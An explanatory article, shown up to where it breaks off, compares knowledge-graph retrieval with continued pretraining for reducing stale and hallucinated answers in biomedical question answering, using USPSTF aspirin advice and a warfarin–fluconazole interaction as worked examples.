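# Knowledge-graph retrieval or continued pretraining: which better reduces stale and hallucinated answers in biomedical question answering

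## What goes wrong in medical answers, and what are the two proposed remedies?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Whatever the model has learned about medicine is spread across those weights, not stored as a list of facts with sources and dates. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), so errors in its answers reach many people.

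A model's training text ends at a date called the training cutoff, and its weights stay fixed until someone trains it again. Guideline changes made after the cutoff are missing from that text. If a guideline changed shortly before the cutoff, the text contains both the old and the new advice, with little to show which applies.

Training of this kind rewards the likely continuation, which may not be true. A model completing the sentence "The panel recommends aspirin for adults aged" will supply a plausible number whether or not its weights encode the right one. Its training data contains millions of examples of the grammar and tone of medical advice but perhaps only a handful that give the exact age limit, so the sentence reads equally well either way. *Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models* (Klila, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) lists the resulting problems: models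 lack recent findings, they produce confident but incorrect output, and readers can seldom trace an answer to its source.

### Stale answers, hallucinated answers and confident errors

Advice on aspirin shows the difference between these faults. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) is an independent panel of experts. Its grades determine which preventive services most American insurers must cover without a copay, according to AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026). In 2016 the panel recommended that certain people in their fifties start low-dose aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke, but it withdrew that recommendation in 2022. The table compares USPSTF's *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease and Colorectal Cancer* (2016) and *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (2022) for people with no history of cardiovascular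 disease, no raised risk of bleeding, and a 10% or greater chance of a cardiovascular event within ten years.

| Age | Advice of April 2016 | Advice of April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | Evidence insufficient | Individual decision (grade C) |
| 50–59 | Start low-dose aspirin (grade B) | Individual decision (grade C) |
| 60–69 | Individual decision (grade C) | Do not start (grade D) |
| 70 and over | Evidence insufficient | Do not start (grade D) |

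The panel changed its mind because of new trials and new analyses of old ones. Pooled trials of low-dose aspirin showed about 12% lower odds of a nonfatal heart attack and about 58% higher odds of major gastrointestinal bleeding, with no significant effect on deaths. The panel also dropped its earlier finding that aspirin reduces colorectal cancer because it judged the evidence inadequate.

Suppose a 55-year-old with a 12% risk asks a model today what the Task Force advises. The answer "It recommends that you start low-dose aspirin" is stale, meaning that it was once correct but has since been superseded. A stale answer can sound prudent. If a 65-year-old is told "that is a decision for you and your doctor," that is the 2016 advice, and the Task Force now recommends against starting aspirin at that age.

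A hallucinated answer is a fluent statement that is false or that no source supports. "The Task Force recommends 325 mg a day for every adult over 30" would be one, since neither statement contains anything like it. So would correct advice that the model credits to a trial nobody ever ran. The difference matters for the choice of remedy because a stale answer comes from a real document that has since lapsed, which a newer document can in principle replace, while a hallucinated answer has no such document to update.

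A stale or hallucinated answer becomes a confident error when the model gives it without any sign of doubt. If the model had added that the recommendation may have changed since its training, the outdated advice to the 55-year-old would still be wrong, but the reader would have a reason to check it. A model can also abstain by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Abstaining on every question would prevent all errors, but abstaining makes a model less useful.

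Whether an answer is stale depends on the authority it is judged against, so a test for staleness has to specify an authority as well as a date. Cleveland Clinic's *Draft USPSTF guidance brings welcome change in advice on aspirin* cites a 2019 guideline from two American heart associations under which doctors may consider low-dose aspirin for patients up to age 70. Giving a 65-year-old an answer based on that guideline would be out of date by the Task Force's standard but not by the heart associations'. The Task Force's 2022 advice appears to stand, since none of the three draft recommendations that AcademyHealth lists from its November 2026 meeting concerned aspirin.

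### Two remedies

Graph retrieval, which many papers call GraphRAG, does not change the model's weights. When a question arrives, software looks up relevant entries in a knowledge graph, a database of entities joined by labelled relations, and adds them to the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. Each entry is a triple of head entity, relation and tail entity, such as (aspirin, increases risk of, gastrointestinal bleeding). Studies often take triples from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), the US National Library of Medicine's combined collection of medical vocabularies, or from PrimeKG, a public graph of diseases, drugs, genes and symptoms. Graph retrieval is a form of retrieval-augmented generation, which means finding material at question time and adding it to the prompt. Text retrieval, another form, adds passages from documents, as a chat assistant does when it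 searches the web. Answering with nothing retrieved is called closed-book.

Graph retrieval is attractive because an editor can correct the graph on the day the advice changes, and each triple can carry its provenance, meaning its source and date. But the graph may not hold the fact in usable form. The aspirin advice, for example, depends on age, risk, bleeding history and year, and a bare triple has no slot for any of them. The prompt may also contradict what the model learned in training (a knowledge conflict), in which case the model's answer may or may not follow the prompt.

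Continued pretraining updates a trained model's weights by resuming its original task, predicting the next word or filling in missing ones, on new text such as journal abstracts or sentences generated from a knowledge graph. Some papers call this continual or domain-adaptive pretraining. BioBERT, which appears often in this literature, is BERT (a general model from 2018 that learned by filling in missing words) after further training on biomedical articles. The new knowledge is then available for every question, with no lookup that could fail. But the weights don't record where a fact came from, each later revision of the advice requires more training, and new text does not delete what the model learned from old text.

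Supervised fine-tuning also changes the weights, but it trains on questions paired with correct answers, whereas continued pretraining uses running text. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) used both by starting from BioBERT, which had already undergone continued pretraining, and fine-tuning it on questions labelled yes, no or maybe. Any gain could come from either step, so a result about fine-tuning does not show what continued pretraining does. Knowledge editing is narrower than both, changing a few weights or adding a small module to alter a single fact, such as the Task Force's advice for people in their fifties, and nothing else.

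### The tests that recur

Most evidence about the two remedies comes from four sets of questions, none designed to detect staleness of the aspirin kind.

**PubMedQA** is built from articles in PubMed, the National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical literature. Jin and colleagues collected papers whose titles are questions, such as whether statins before coronary bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They kept each abstract, without its conclusion, as evidence. Two annotators, only one of whom could see the conclusion, labelled 1,000 questions yes, no or maybe and settled disagreements by discussion. Half of these questions form the test. Since 55.2% of the labels are "yes", a program that always answers yes scores about 55%. A single human reader working without the conclusion scored 78.0%.

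In PubMedQA, the correct answer is what one paper concluded when it was published. For the statin question, that is "yes", based on about 200 patients at one hospital between 2004 and 2007. If larger trials have since suggested otherwise, the answer key has not changed, and a model with current knowledge is marked wrong. The benchmark also reveals little about fabrication, because a one-word answer can't contain an invented dose or citation. The answer "maybe" means that the paper's finding was inconclusive, so it isn't a way to abstain, and a model that chooses it out of ignorance will be right about one time in nine.

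**BioASQ** is an annual competition, running since 2012, in which biomedical experts write questions from their own work. According to *BioASQ-QA* (Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues, 2023), each expert searches PubMed, marks the passages that answer the question and bases the answer on them rather than on personal experience. Experts avoid controversial questions and discard any that the literature cannot answer adequately. Some questions ask for a name, a list or a summary, but studies of the two remedies often use only the yes-or-no ones. Klila and colleagues, for example, tested on 140 of them, so each question is worth 0.7 percentage points, and a score near 75% has a margin of sampling error of about seven points either way. A score near 50% on the 500 questions of PubMedQA has a margin of a little over four points.

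Avoiding controversial topics excludes much of the advice that goes stale. The yes-or-no format has also become easy for the strongest systems. In the 2026 round, the leading entries had perfect scores on yes-or-no questions in all four batches when they were given passages chosen by experts (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of BioASQ 2026*). The best scores on questions asking for a name were between 0.400 and 0.588, on a measure that also runs from 0 to 1.

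A side competition, Synergy, comes closer to the problem of changing knowledge. Its experts ask about developing topics without knowing whether an answer exists yet. They mark a question as ready once there is enough evidence to answer it. In 2026 the organisers posed 63 new questions and reopened three from earlier years so that answers could be updated with newer evidence. None of the 63 was ready in the first round. The organisers scored answers only on questions marked ready, so a system that correctly declined to answer the others got no credit.

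**MedQA** comes from medical licensing exams. For *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) gathered 12,723 English questions from real and mock US exams, and 1,273 of these form the test set. Each question has four options and one right answer, so random guessing scores 25%. Many describe a patient and ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best treatment. Two physicians checked 100 sampled questions and found that 18 standard textbooks held enough evidence to answer 88. The best system in 2020 scored 36.7%. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, May 2026) reported an average of 78.4% in an evaluation of 61 models, and Warner and colleagues regard tests of medical recall as mostly saturated.

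MedQA's answer key dates from 2020 at the latest. A question in it about aspirin for a healthy 55-year-old at raised risk would be scored against the 2016 advice, so a model that had learned the 2022 revision would be marked wrong. Most textbook knowledge changes slowly, so MedQA measures how much medicine a model knows better than how current that knowledge is. The questions are also multiple choice, so a model that doesn't know the answer still picks an option, and the score doesn't show whether a right answer was known or guessed, or whether a wrong one was outdated or made up.

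**HealthBench**, from OpenAI, consists entirely of free-text answers, whereas BioASQ asks for both short answers and a written paragraph. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that HealthBench has 5,000 realistic scenarios, which 262 doctors from 60 countries helped to write, and about 48,000 marking criteria. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a second language model judges whether the answer meets it. The score for a conversation is the points earned divided by the positive points available, and the final score is the average over all conversations. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the judge, while Warner and colleagues used the cheaper GPT-5 mini, and scores from different papers may not be comparable for that reason alone.

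HealthBench uses free-form answers, in which a model can invent facts or express doubt, and its scores can reflect either if a physician wrote a criterion for it. The total can still conceal an invention, because good points offset bad ones; *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with stricter marking, calls this scoring "compensatory". In a made-up example, three good points are worth 8, 7 and 5, and citing a trial that does not exist loses 6. An answer that makes all three points and invents the trial scores 14 out of 20, or 70%, while an answer that invents nothing but misses the 7-point item scores 13, or 65%. On staleness, *GAPS* (2025), a rival benchmark built from clinical guidelines, objects that HealthBench's criteria have no formal link to the hierarchy of medical evidence. The design therefore does not guarantee that a criterion matches current guidance.

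### Why higher accuracy is not enough

Researchers usually report accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, on PubMedQA, MedQA and the yes-or-no questions of BioASQ. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. The following numbers are invented, for a model that answers 100 questions before and after a remedy.

| | Right | Stale | Hallucinated | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
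| Before | 60 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| After | 70 | 16 | 14 | 0 |

A model's accuracy can rise by ten points while its wrong answers double, if it stops abstaining and guesses instead. A patient might well prefer the earlier version. Even if neither version abstains, a ten-point gain could come entirely from fewer stale answers or entirely from fewer fabrications. To count stale answers, a tester needs questions whose correct answer has changed, with both the old and new answers recorded. Counting fabrications means checking each claim in a free-text answer against sources.

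## How does retrieval over a knowledge graph work?

Graph retrieval is a chain of programs that runs between a user's question and the model's answer. Software recognises the medical entities in the question, matches each one to a node (an entry in the graph) and fetches the triples connected to those nodes. It discards triples that look irrelevant, rewrites the rest as text and places them in the prompt. The language model then writes its answer. Mistakes carry forward, so if the software fails to find a drug's node, no later step will supply the facts attached to it.

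A user might ask, "Does fluconazole raise the bleeding risk of warfarin?" Warfarin prevents blood clots, and fluconazole treats fungal infections. Fluconazole does raise the risk, because it blocks CYP2C9, a liver enzyme that breaks down warfarin, so warfarin builds up in the blood. The pharmacology is standard, but the triples, prompt and answer below are invented for illustration and do not come from a tested system.

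*Biomedical knowledge graph-optimized prompt generation for large language models* (Soman, Rose and colleagues, 2024) describes a real pipeline in enough detail to follow. The system, KG-RAG, connects GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 to SPOKE, a large biomedical graph run from the University of California, San Francisco. Those models are old now, but the order of the steps is still in use. *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models* (Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 studies that supply UMLS to language models and found much the same stages, although some systems pass the triples to a separate neural network instead of writing them into the prompt.

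### Recognising entities and matching them to nodes

In the example, the software has to pick out "fluconazole", "warfarin" and "bleeding". For this step, Soman and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to list the diseases in a question. Many other systems use scispaCy or MetaMap, older tools that find medical terms and look them up in UMLS.

Matching a term in the question to a node is a separate problem because the graph may use a different name. It might list bleeding as "haemorrhage", and a patient might type the brand name Coumadin for warfarin. Soman and colleagues handled this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a small language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They computed an embedding for every disease name in SPOKE and chose the node whose embedding was closest to that of the name in the question, which gave the right node 99.7% of the time.

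Sometimes the graph has no node for something the question mentions. According to *Comic*, a paper on finding new uses for existing drugs, the graph Hetionet covers 137 diseases, SPOKE 10,932 and PrimeKG 17,080. The main version of KG-RAG recognised only diseases. When it found none, it used the five disease nodes whose embeddings were nearest to that of the whole question. For a question about warfarin and fluconazole, it might well have retrieved facts about clotting disorders and missed CYP2C9. Soman and colleagues also built a trial version that covers more than 87,000 nodes, including compounds and proteins.

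Matching can also go wrong unnoticed. Zeng and colleagues checked by hand the 219 UMLS concepts that the two older tools assigned to 40 answer options from ten MedQA questions. Only 35.6% of MetaMap's matches and 46.7% of scispaCy's were correct, and the rest were wrong or too general to be useful. MetaMap found at least one correct concept for all 40 options, while scispaCy missed four. Stricter matching therefore reduces noise but leaves more options without a correct concept, though ten questions are too few to estimate the size of either effect.

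The gaps matter most in multiple-choice tests, where the options are short phrases with little context. QA-GNN, an influential system from 2021, found no concept in 58.8% of the answer options in the MedQA test set, against 3.3% of the question texts. Its code filled these gaps with placeholders, using the amino acid serine for questions and ethanol for answers. Zeng and colleagues found this by reading the released code of QA-GNN and related systems, since none of the papers they reviewed disclosed it. Replacing the placeholders with random concepts, or retrieving nothing in those cases, changed QA-GNN's accuracy by less than a point.

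### Fetching the triples

The simplest method is a one-hop lookup, which returns every triple that touches a matched node. For the two drugs in the example, it might return these:

- (fluconazole, inhibits, CYP2C9)
- (fluconazole, treats, candidiasis)
- (CYP2C9, metabolises, warfarin)
- (warfarin, treats, deep vein thrombosis)
- (warfarin, increases risk of, bleeding)

One hop is enough here because the question names both drugs and the enzyme is a neighbour of each. KG-RAG works this way, using a fixed query template for SPOKE in which only the node name changes. It also filters the results, for example by keeping only treatments that have reached phase 3 trials and dropping gene-disease links that came from automatic text mining.

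A question such as "Which antifungals are safer with warfarin?" needs multi-step traversal because it names neither the enzyme nor the other drugs. The software has to go from warfarin to CYP2C9, then to the drugs that inhibit CYP2C9, and then remove those drugs from a list of antifungals. The last step can produce errors because an antifungal with no "inhibits CYP2C9" triple may be safe in this respect, or nobody may have entered the fact.

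Each additional step also brings in far more material. When Zeng and colleagues followed UMLS relations outwards from the concepts in PubMedQA questions, the number of nodes grew from thousands at two steps to more than a million at five. On MedQA, two steps from every matched concept gave an average of 46,871 nodes per item. Keeping only paths from a concept in the question to one in an answer option cut this to 537, but this filter can't be used on a patient's question, which has no answer options.

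A third method lets a language model write a database query. SPOKE runs on the database software Neo4j, whose query language is Cypher, and a query for the warfarin question could look like this:

```
MATCH (:Drug {name: "fluconazole"})-[:INHIBITS]->(e:Enzyme)
      -[:METABOLISES]->(:Drug {name: "warfarin"})
RETURN e
```

A language model can write its own query to the graph, such as one for every enzyme that fluconazole inhibits and that metabolises warfarin. This lets it handle questions that no programmer anticipated, but the queries can fail over small differences in how names are written. Soman and colleagues compared this method with KG-RAG on 100 questions about links between diseases and genes. The model-written queries retrieved the right facts for 75% of the questions, against 97% for KG-RAG. When the researchers put the names in the questions into lower case, the model-written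 queries fell to 0% because they required an exact match, while KG-RAG stayed at 97%. Writing queries also used about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) per question, against 3,700 for KG-RAG, because the prompt has to describe the structure of the graph. The comparison favours KG-RAG somewhat, since its own developers wrote the questions from SPOKE.

A model can correct its own query if the software returns the error message or empty result and lets it try again. *ReGraM* (2026), a medical system, applies a similar loop to triples. When a checking step judges a triple false, another prompt has the model revise it using only permitted relations and entities already in the question or triple. Such loops should catch a misspelt name more easily than a misunderstanding, because a query based on a misunderstanding can still run without error. An empty result may mean either that there is no interaction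 or that the query was wrong. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) still lists translating a clinical request into a precise query as difficult, though its evidence concerns patient records, not knowledge graphs.

Retrieval can also work without a language model. A programmer writes the query once, with blanks for the two drug names, and the software displays what the database holds on that pair. Such a tool can't invent an interaction, and any error in its output comes from the graph or the query. But it answers only the questions somebody prepared for, and it can't handle a phrase like "my mother's blood thinner" in place of a drug name.

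### Ranking and trimming

A much-studied disease or drug may have thousands of neighbours, so most systems rank the triples and keep a few. KG-RAG embeds the question and each triple and scores their similarity. It keeps a triple only if its score is at least 0.5 and in the top quarter for that node, up to a limit that its developers usually set at 150.

Similarity is an imperfect guide to relevance. The question about bleeding shares a word with both (CYP2C9, metabolises, warfarin) and (warfarin, treats, deep vein thrombosis), but only the first helps answer it. If the cut removes either half of the link through CYP2C9, the explanation is lost. This problem seems to affect questions about two things most. In the KG-RAG developers' own tuning tests, the average overlap between GPT-4's answers and the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.67 for questions about one disease and 0.40 for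 questions about two.

In the systems that Zeng and colleagues examined, trimming the sets of triples made the earlier matching failures worse. QA-GNN and two of its successors cut each set to 200 nodes, a limit that 70% to 73% of test items exceeded. After the cut, only about 1.5 concepts from the answer option remained on average, so the model had little evidence to distinguish the options.

Answer quality also depends on how the triples are bundled. *Dissecting GraphRAG* (Nishida, Munne and colleagues, 2026) varied one step at a time on 384 questions generated from a graph of 1,500 PubMed abstracts, such as which diseases two given drugs can both cause. With hand-annotated triples, GPT-4o named 56.7% of the correct items when given entities bundled with their immediate neighbours, 28.6% when given single triples, and 24.4% when given large clusters. Retrieving more bundles helped only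 up to about 20. The measure counts correct items but does not penalise false ones, so the results are weak evidence about fabrication.

### From triples to an answer

Language models read text, so the software has to convert the triples into text. KG-RAG does this with a template, which turns a triple linking hypertension to the gene VHL into "disease hypertension associates Gene VHL". The wording is clumsy but adds nothing that isn't in the triple. A language model can instead write a fluent summary of the triples. Nishida and colleagues tested both methods, and the template led to 56.7% correct items, against 33.5% for the summaries. The summaries left out facts and sometimes introduced unsupported ones, so a hallucination can enter the prompt before the model starts answering.

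For the warfarin question, the finished prompt might read:

> Answer from the facts below. If they are not sufficient, say so.
> Fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9. CYP2C9 metabolises warfarin. Warfarin increases the risk of bleeding.
> Does fluconazole raise the bleeding risk of warfarin?

A good answer would be: "Yes. Fluconazole inhibits the enzyme that breaks down warfarin, so warfarin can build up and make bleeding more likely." Most of this answer comes from the prompt, but no triple contains the step "so warfarin can build up", so the model has to supply it from its training.

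This step is sound for warfarin, but not always. Omeprazole, a drug for stomach acid, inhibits the enzyme CYP2C19, and CYP2C19 metabolises clopidogrel, another drug against clots. These two triples have the same structure as the pair for warfarin. But the body has to convert clopidogrel into its active form, and CYP2C19 helps do this, so inhibiting the enzyme weakens the drug's effect. A model that relied only on the structure of the triples would get the direction of the effect wrong, even though both triples are true.

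Errors arise at this last stage even when retrieval works. *STEM* (2026) reports an analysis of the wrong answers produced with its general-purpose graph retrieval method. Retrieval had gone wrong in 57.3% of these cases. In the other 42.7%, the method had retrieved the right structure, and most of these errors occurred because the model failed to extract the answer from the prompt.

Developers also have to decide what the system does when the graph returns too little evidence. If ReGraM retrieves at least ten facts, it uses a strict mode in which the prompt restricts the model to those facts. If the evidence is insufficient, the model instead generates likely triples from a permitted list of entities and relations. This lets the system keep answering, but the generated triples come from the model's weights and have no source or date. They also have the same form as curated triples.

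### Triples compared with passages

Text retrieval has fewer steps than graph retrieval because it doesn't require matching entities or building a graph. Software splits documents into passages, computes an embedding for each and fetches the passages closest to the question. A new guideline becomes searchable as soon as someone adds it to the collection. A passage also keeps its context, which in a guideline usually includes the patients, the dose and the date.

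A search for passages that resemble the question can fail when the answer is split between two documents. For example, one paper may report that fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9 and another that CYP2C9 breaks down warfarin, with neither mentioning both drugs, and the search may find only one of them. In a knowledge graph, both facts connect to the CYP2C9 node, so retrieval can follow the links from fluconazole to warfarin. But if a single drug label describes the interaction directly, that passage is more useful than the chain of links because it can include the size of the effect and what to do about it.

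Nishida and colleagues found that passage retrieval improved little as they fetched more, whereas graph retrieval improved steadily, although it did slightly worse than passage retrieval with default settings. Their questions were built from a graph, so they suit graph retrieval. Some newer systems combine the two. *MedJudgeRAG* (2026) has the model extract a small graph for each question from the documents it is given. Entity names must appear word for word in the documents, and each entity carries the identifiers of the documents that support it. There is no permanent graph to maintain, so the facts are as current as the documents, but the model can still extract them incorrectly.

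### What a plain triple leaves out

The triple (fluconazole, inhibits, CYP2C9) is the same for a single capsule as for weeks of daily treatment, and it does not give the size of the effect. Triples lose even more detail when they represent guideline advice. PrimeKG has only three relations between a drug and a disease, according to *Bridging the computational-experimental gap*: indication, contraindication and off-label use. None of them can express advice that changes with age, such as the Task Force's advice on aspirin.

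A qualified edge is a triple with additional fields. The aspirin advice for a 55-year-old could take this form, in an invented layout:

| Field | Older edge | Newer edge |
|---|---|---|
| Triple | (low-dose aspirin, recommended for, preventing a first heart attack or stroke) | (low-dose aspirin, individual decision for, preventing a first heart attack or stroke) |
| Age | 50–59 | 40–59 |
| Ten-year risk | 10% or more | 10% or more |
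| Raised bleeding risk | No | No |
| Strength | Grade B | Grade C |
| In force | April 2016 to April 2022 | From April 2022 |
| Source | Task Force, 2016 | Task Force, 2022 |

With these fields, the software can filter by age and date before anything reaches the model. The 2016 advice stays in the graph as history, but a query for today's advice won't return it. A plain triple lacks these fields, so both versions could end up in the prompt.

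Graphs already store some of this. SPOKE's edges keep their source and, where available, statistics such as p-values and odds ratios (Morris, Soman and colleagues, 2023, *The scalable precision medicine open knowledge engine (SPOKE)*). OptimusKG, from the laboratory that made PrimeKG, attaches 67 million properties to its nodes and edges (Vittor, Noori and colleagues, 2026, *Unifying biomedical knowledge in a modern multimodal graph*). However, it allows only one edge between any two entities, so the two aspirin entries above would have to share one. If sources disagree about the relation, a fixed priority list determines which relation the edge records. The edge keeps the other claims as properties, with a flag for certain kinds of conflict.

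Common standards are less advanced. *Desiderata for a biomedical knowledge network* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a meeting of graph builders convened under the US National Institutes of Health, describes existing standards for context and provenance as incomplete. It gives the Biolink model, a shared vocabulary for biomedical graphs, as an example of the direction to take.

Retrieval systems also often drop qualifiers before the graph's content reaches the prompt. Of the 25 studies that Zeng and colleagues reviewed, 88% reduced UMLS to plain triples. Systems that wrote UMLS content into the prompt mostly kept names and relations and left out the definitions, attributes and provenance that UMLS provides.

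### How graphs go out of date

A correction reaches users only after curators of a source database notice the new finding, the database publishes a release, the graph's builders merge it, and whoever runs the question-answering system installs the new version. The graphs that appear most often in this literature differ considerably in how quickly this happens.

| Graph or source | Who decides what goes in | How often it changes | What happens to a dropped fact |
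|---|---|---|---|
| UMLS | The National Library of Medicine (NLM) merges vocabularies that other bodies maintain | Every May and November | It leaves the next release, and a history file lists it |
| SPOKE | A California team imports 41 databases, mostly of experimental results | Weekly, as of 2023 | It is absent from the next build |
| PrimeKG | A Harvard team merged 20 sources | The published files date from June 2021 | It stays in the published files |
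| DrugBank, a source for many graphs | DrugBank's own curators | A graph is as current as the copy its builders obtained | It stays until the builders obtain a newer copy |

NLM's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026) describes the release of 4 May 2026, which has about 3.53 million concepts from 195 source vocabularies. Only 32 English sources and 49 translations were updated, so more than half of the vocabularies carried over unchanged and may contain old material. Researchers also often use older releases. Only four of the studies that Zeng and colleagues reviewed named the release they used, and the latest was from 2023. The popular tool scispaCy uses a 2020 version of UMLS by default, which has no entries for drugs added later.

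According to notes in the PrimeKG code repository, the maintainers updated their scripts in July 2023 so that users could build a newer version of the graph, but left the published files unchanged. Anyone who downloads those files gets the 2021 graph.

Radwan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PrimeKG-CL*, rebuilt PrimeKG with data from July 2023 to measure how much it had changed. About 889,000 of the original 8.1 million edges (11%) had disappeared, and 5.83 million new ones had appeared. (The original total is exactly twice the 4,050,249 relationships that Chandak, Huang and Zitnik (2023) reported in *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine*, presumably because the files hold each one in both directions.) The 11% includes changes from reorganised disease and gene classifications, so it doesn't measure how many findings were refuted. It also covers drugs poorly. Licensing terms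 kept the researchers from querying DrugBank and UMLS again, so facts from those sources could not show any change. Five relation types for drug–protein and drug–drug interactions, which a question about warfarin and fluconazole depends on, also dropped out because their source vocabulary had been retired.

Automatic extraction is the obvious way to keep a knowledge graph current. In *A retrieval-augmented knowledge mining method with deep thinking LLMs*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to extract triples from the abstracts of 15,585 cancer papers. To merge different names for the same thing, their software found the five closest standard terms for each entity, and the model chose among them. But they included only papers with more than ten citations, which excludes much of the newest work because citations take time to accumulate.

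Extraction also introduces errors. Nishida and colleagues compared extracted triples with human annotations of the same abstracts. GPT-4o mini, prompted with a few examples, found 90.2% of the annotated relations, but only 38.2% of the relations it produced were correct. Smaller models fine-tuned for the task found 70.2%, and 66.0% of the relations they produced were correct. The noisier graph also led to worse answers.

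Curated sources are hard to audit by checking them against the literature. Vittor and colleagues had an AI agent search for evidence on a sample of OptimusKG's edges, and it found support for 70.0%. The unsupported edges came mostly from experimental and genomic databases, whose results may not have appeared in papers yet, so the remaining 30% are not necessarily wrong. The agent also made mistakes, finding some support for about one in six edges that the researchers had made up. Wu and colleagues consider expert review of whole graphs too laborious to scale. They recommend software that compares successive versions and alerts curators when a meaning has changed.

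How easily a curator can delete a retracted finding depends mainly on whether the graph records where each fact came from. In the graph that Feng and colleagues built, every edge carries the identifier of its source paper, so a curator could list all the edges from a retracted paper with one query, check whether another paper supports them, and remove those without other support. Vittor and colleagues note that most biomedical graphs have no such record. Without it, a curator has to search for the claim itself, under every name it might have. If builders reconstruct the graph from its sources, as SPOKE's do, a deletion in a source takes effect at the next build, but existing copies of the graph keep the old fact.

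Deleting an outdated edge can also backfire. If a curator removes the 2016 aspirin edge without replacing it, a lookup returns no advice on aspirin, and the model may answer from its weights, which may still contain the 2016 advice. An edge recording that the Task Force withdrew the recommendation in April 2022 would be safer, because it would put the withdrawal into the prompt.

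## How does continued pretraining put medical facts into a model's weights?

Without a knowledge graph, a model answers from its weights, and continued pretraining changes what those weights encode. Developers run new text through a trained model and, after each batch, adjust the weights slightly so that the model predicts that text better. A fact enters the weights only in the sense that the adjustments make the right words more likely.

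### The two training objectives

Most chat models learn by next-word prediction. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which Li and Goyal (2025), in *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, write in essentially this form:

> L = − Σ log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here xₙ is the nth token of the text, P is the probability that the model gave it after reading the earlier tokens, and the sum runs over the whole text. For example, if the enzyme's name in "Fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9" is one token and the model gives it a probability of 2%, that token adds −log 0.02, or about 3.9, to the loss. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, then adjusts all the weights to lower it. Once the probability reaches 40%, the token adds only about 0.9.

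BERT and BioBERT learn by filling in missing words. Sakhovskiy and Tutubalina (2025), in *BALI*, give the loss as:

> L = − Σ log p(tᵢ | H), summed over the hidden tokens only

The software hides some tokens, usually about 15%, and H is the model's internal representation of the text with those gaps. The model can use words on both sides of a gap. In "Fluconazole inhibits ___, so warfarin builds up", the most useful clue comes after the gap, which a next-word model would not yet have read. But the missing word, "CYP2C9", counts towards the loss only when the software hides it, in roughly one reading in seven, whereas next-word training counts every token in every reading.

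Missing-word models are small and don't write free text, so researchers usually fine-tune them to pick a label such as yes or no. They are still used; for example, *CardioLM* (2026), a set of multilingual cardiology models, applies missing-word training to existing general and biomedical models of 110 to 270 million weights. Its developers split the text into portions, train each model on the first portion five times, and then continue training the resulting model on the next.

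Neither formula has a term for truth, date or source, so predicting the Task Force's 2016 aspirin advice lowers the loss in the same way as predicting its 2022 advice. Li and Goyal note that next-word training favours frequent information over recent information.

### Turning a triple into a training sentence

Both objectives need running text, so a developer who wants to train on a knowledge graph has to write its triples out first. Sakhovskiy and Tutubalina do this for UMLS with a simple template. They start with one of a concept's names, chosen at random, and then add each neighbouring triple as head name, relation and tail name, with a separator after each. For warfarin the result might look like this (an invented example):

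> Coumadin | CYP2C9 metabolises warfarin | amiodarone interacts with warfarin sodium |

Varying the names helps the model learn that they refer to the same drug, but no patient or doctor writes this way. A language model can turn the same triple into more natural text. For (fluconazole, inhibits, CYP2C9), it might produce:

- "The antifungal fluconazole blocks the liver enzyme CYP2C9."
- "CYP2C9 is one of the enzymes that fluconazole inhibits."
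- "Which liver enzyme does fluconazole block? CYP2C9."
- "Someone on warfarin who starts fluconazole may bleed more easily, because fluconazole slows the breakdown of warfarin."

The reversed version matters because a model that has learned "A is B" does not reliably learn "B is A", a known weakness that Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) mention in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*. The last version is the most useful for answering questions but also the riskiest, because it adds a step that the triple doesn't contain. If the language model gets that step wrong, training stores the error along with the fact.

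### Why one mention is rarely enough

How often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether the model can recall it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found this at six stages in the training of OLMo, a model whose training data is public. Recall rose almost linearly with the logarithm of frequency, so going from 10 mentions to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Facts about aspirin therefore have a large advantage over a rare drug interaction, and the old aspirin advice has an advantage over the new because writers had six years to repeat it before the panel withdrew it.

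Models can learn to recite a sentence after a few exposures, though reciting it is easier than using what it means. In a small experiment, *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023) found that models fell far short of perfect recall after seeing ordinary sentences once, but that most came close after three exposures.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured that difference with invented facts, such as a metal called Zorvathine that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They taught the facts to Qwen3 models with four and eight billion weights. One group of models was trained on the same statement repeated in two fixed formats. The other was trained on 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences. The researchers then asked new questions,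 such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. They marked separately whether each response contained the relevant fact and whether it answered the question correctly.

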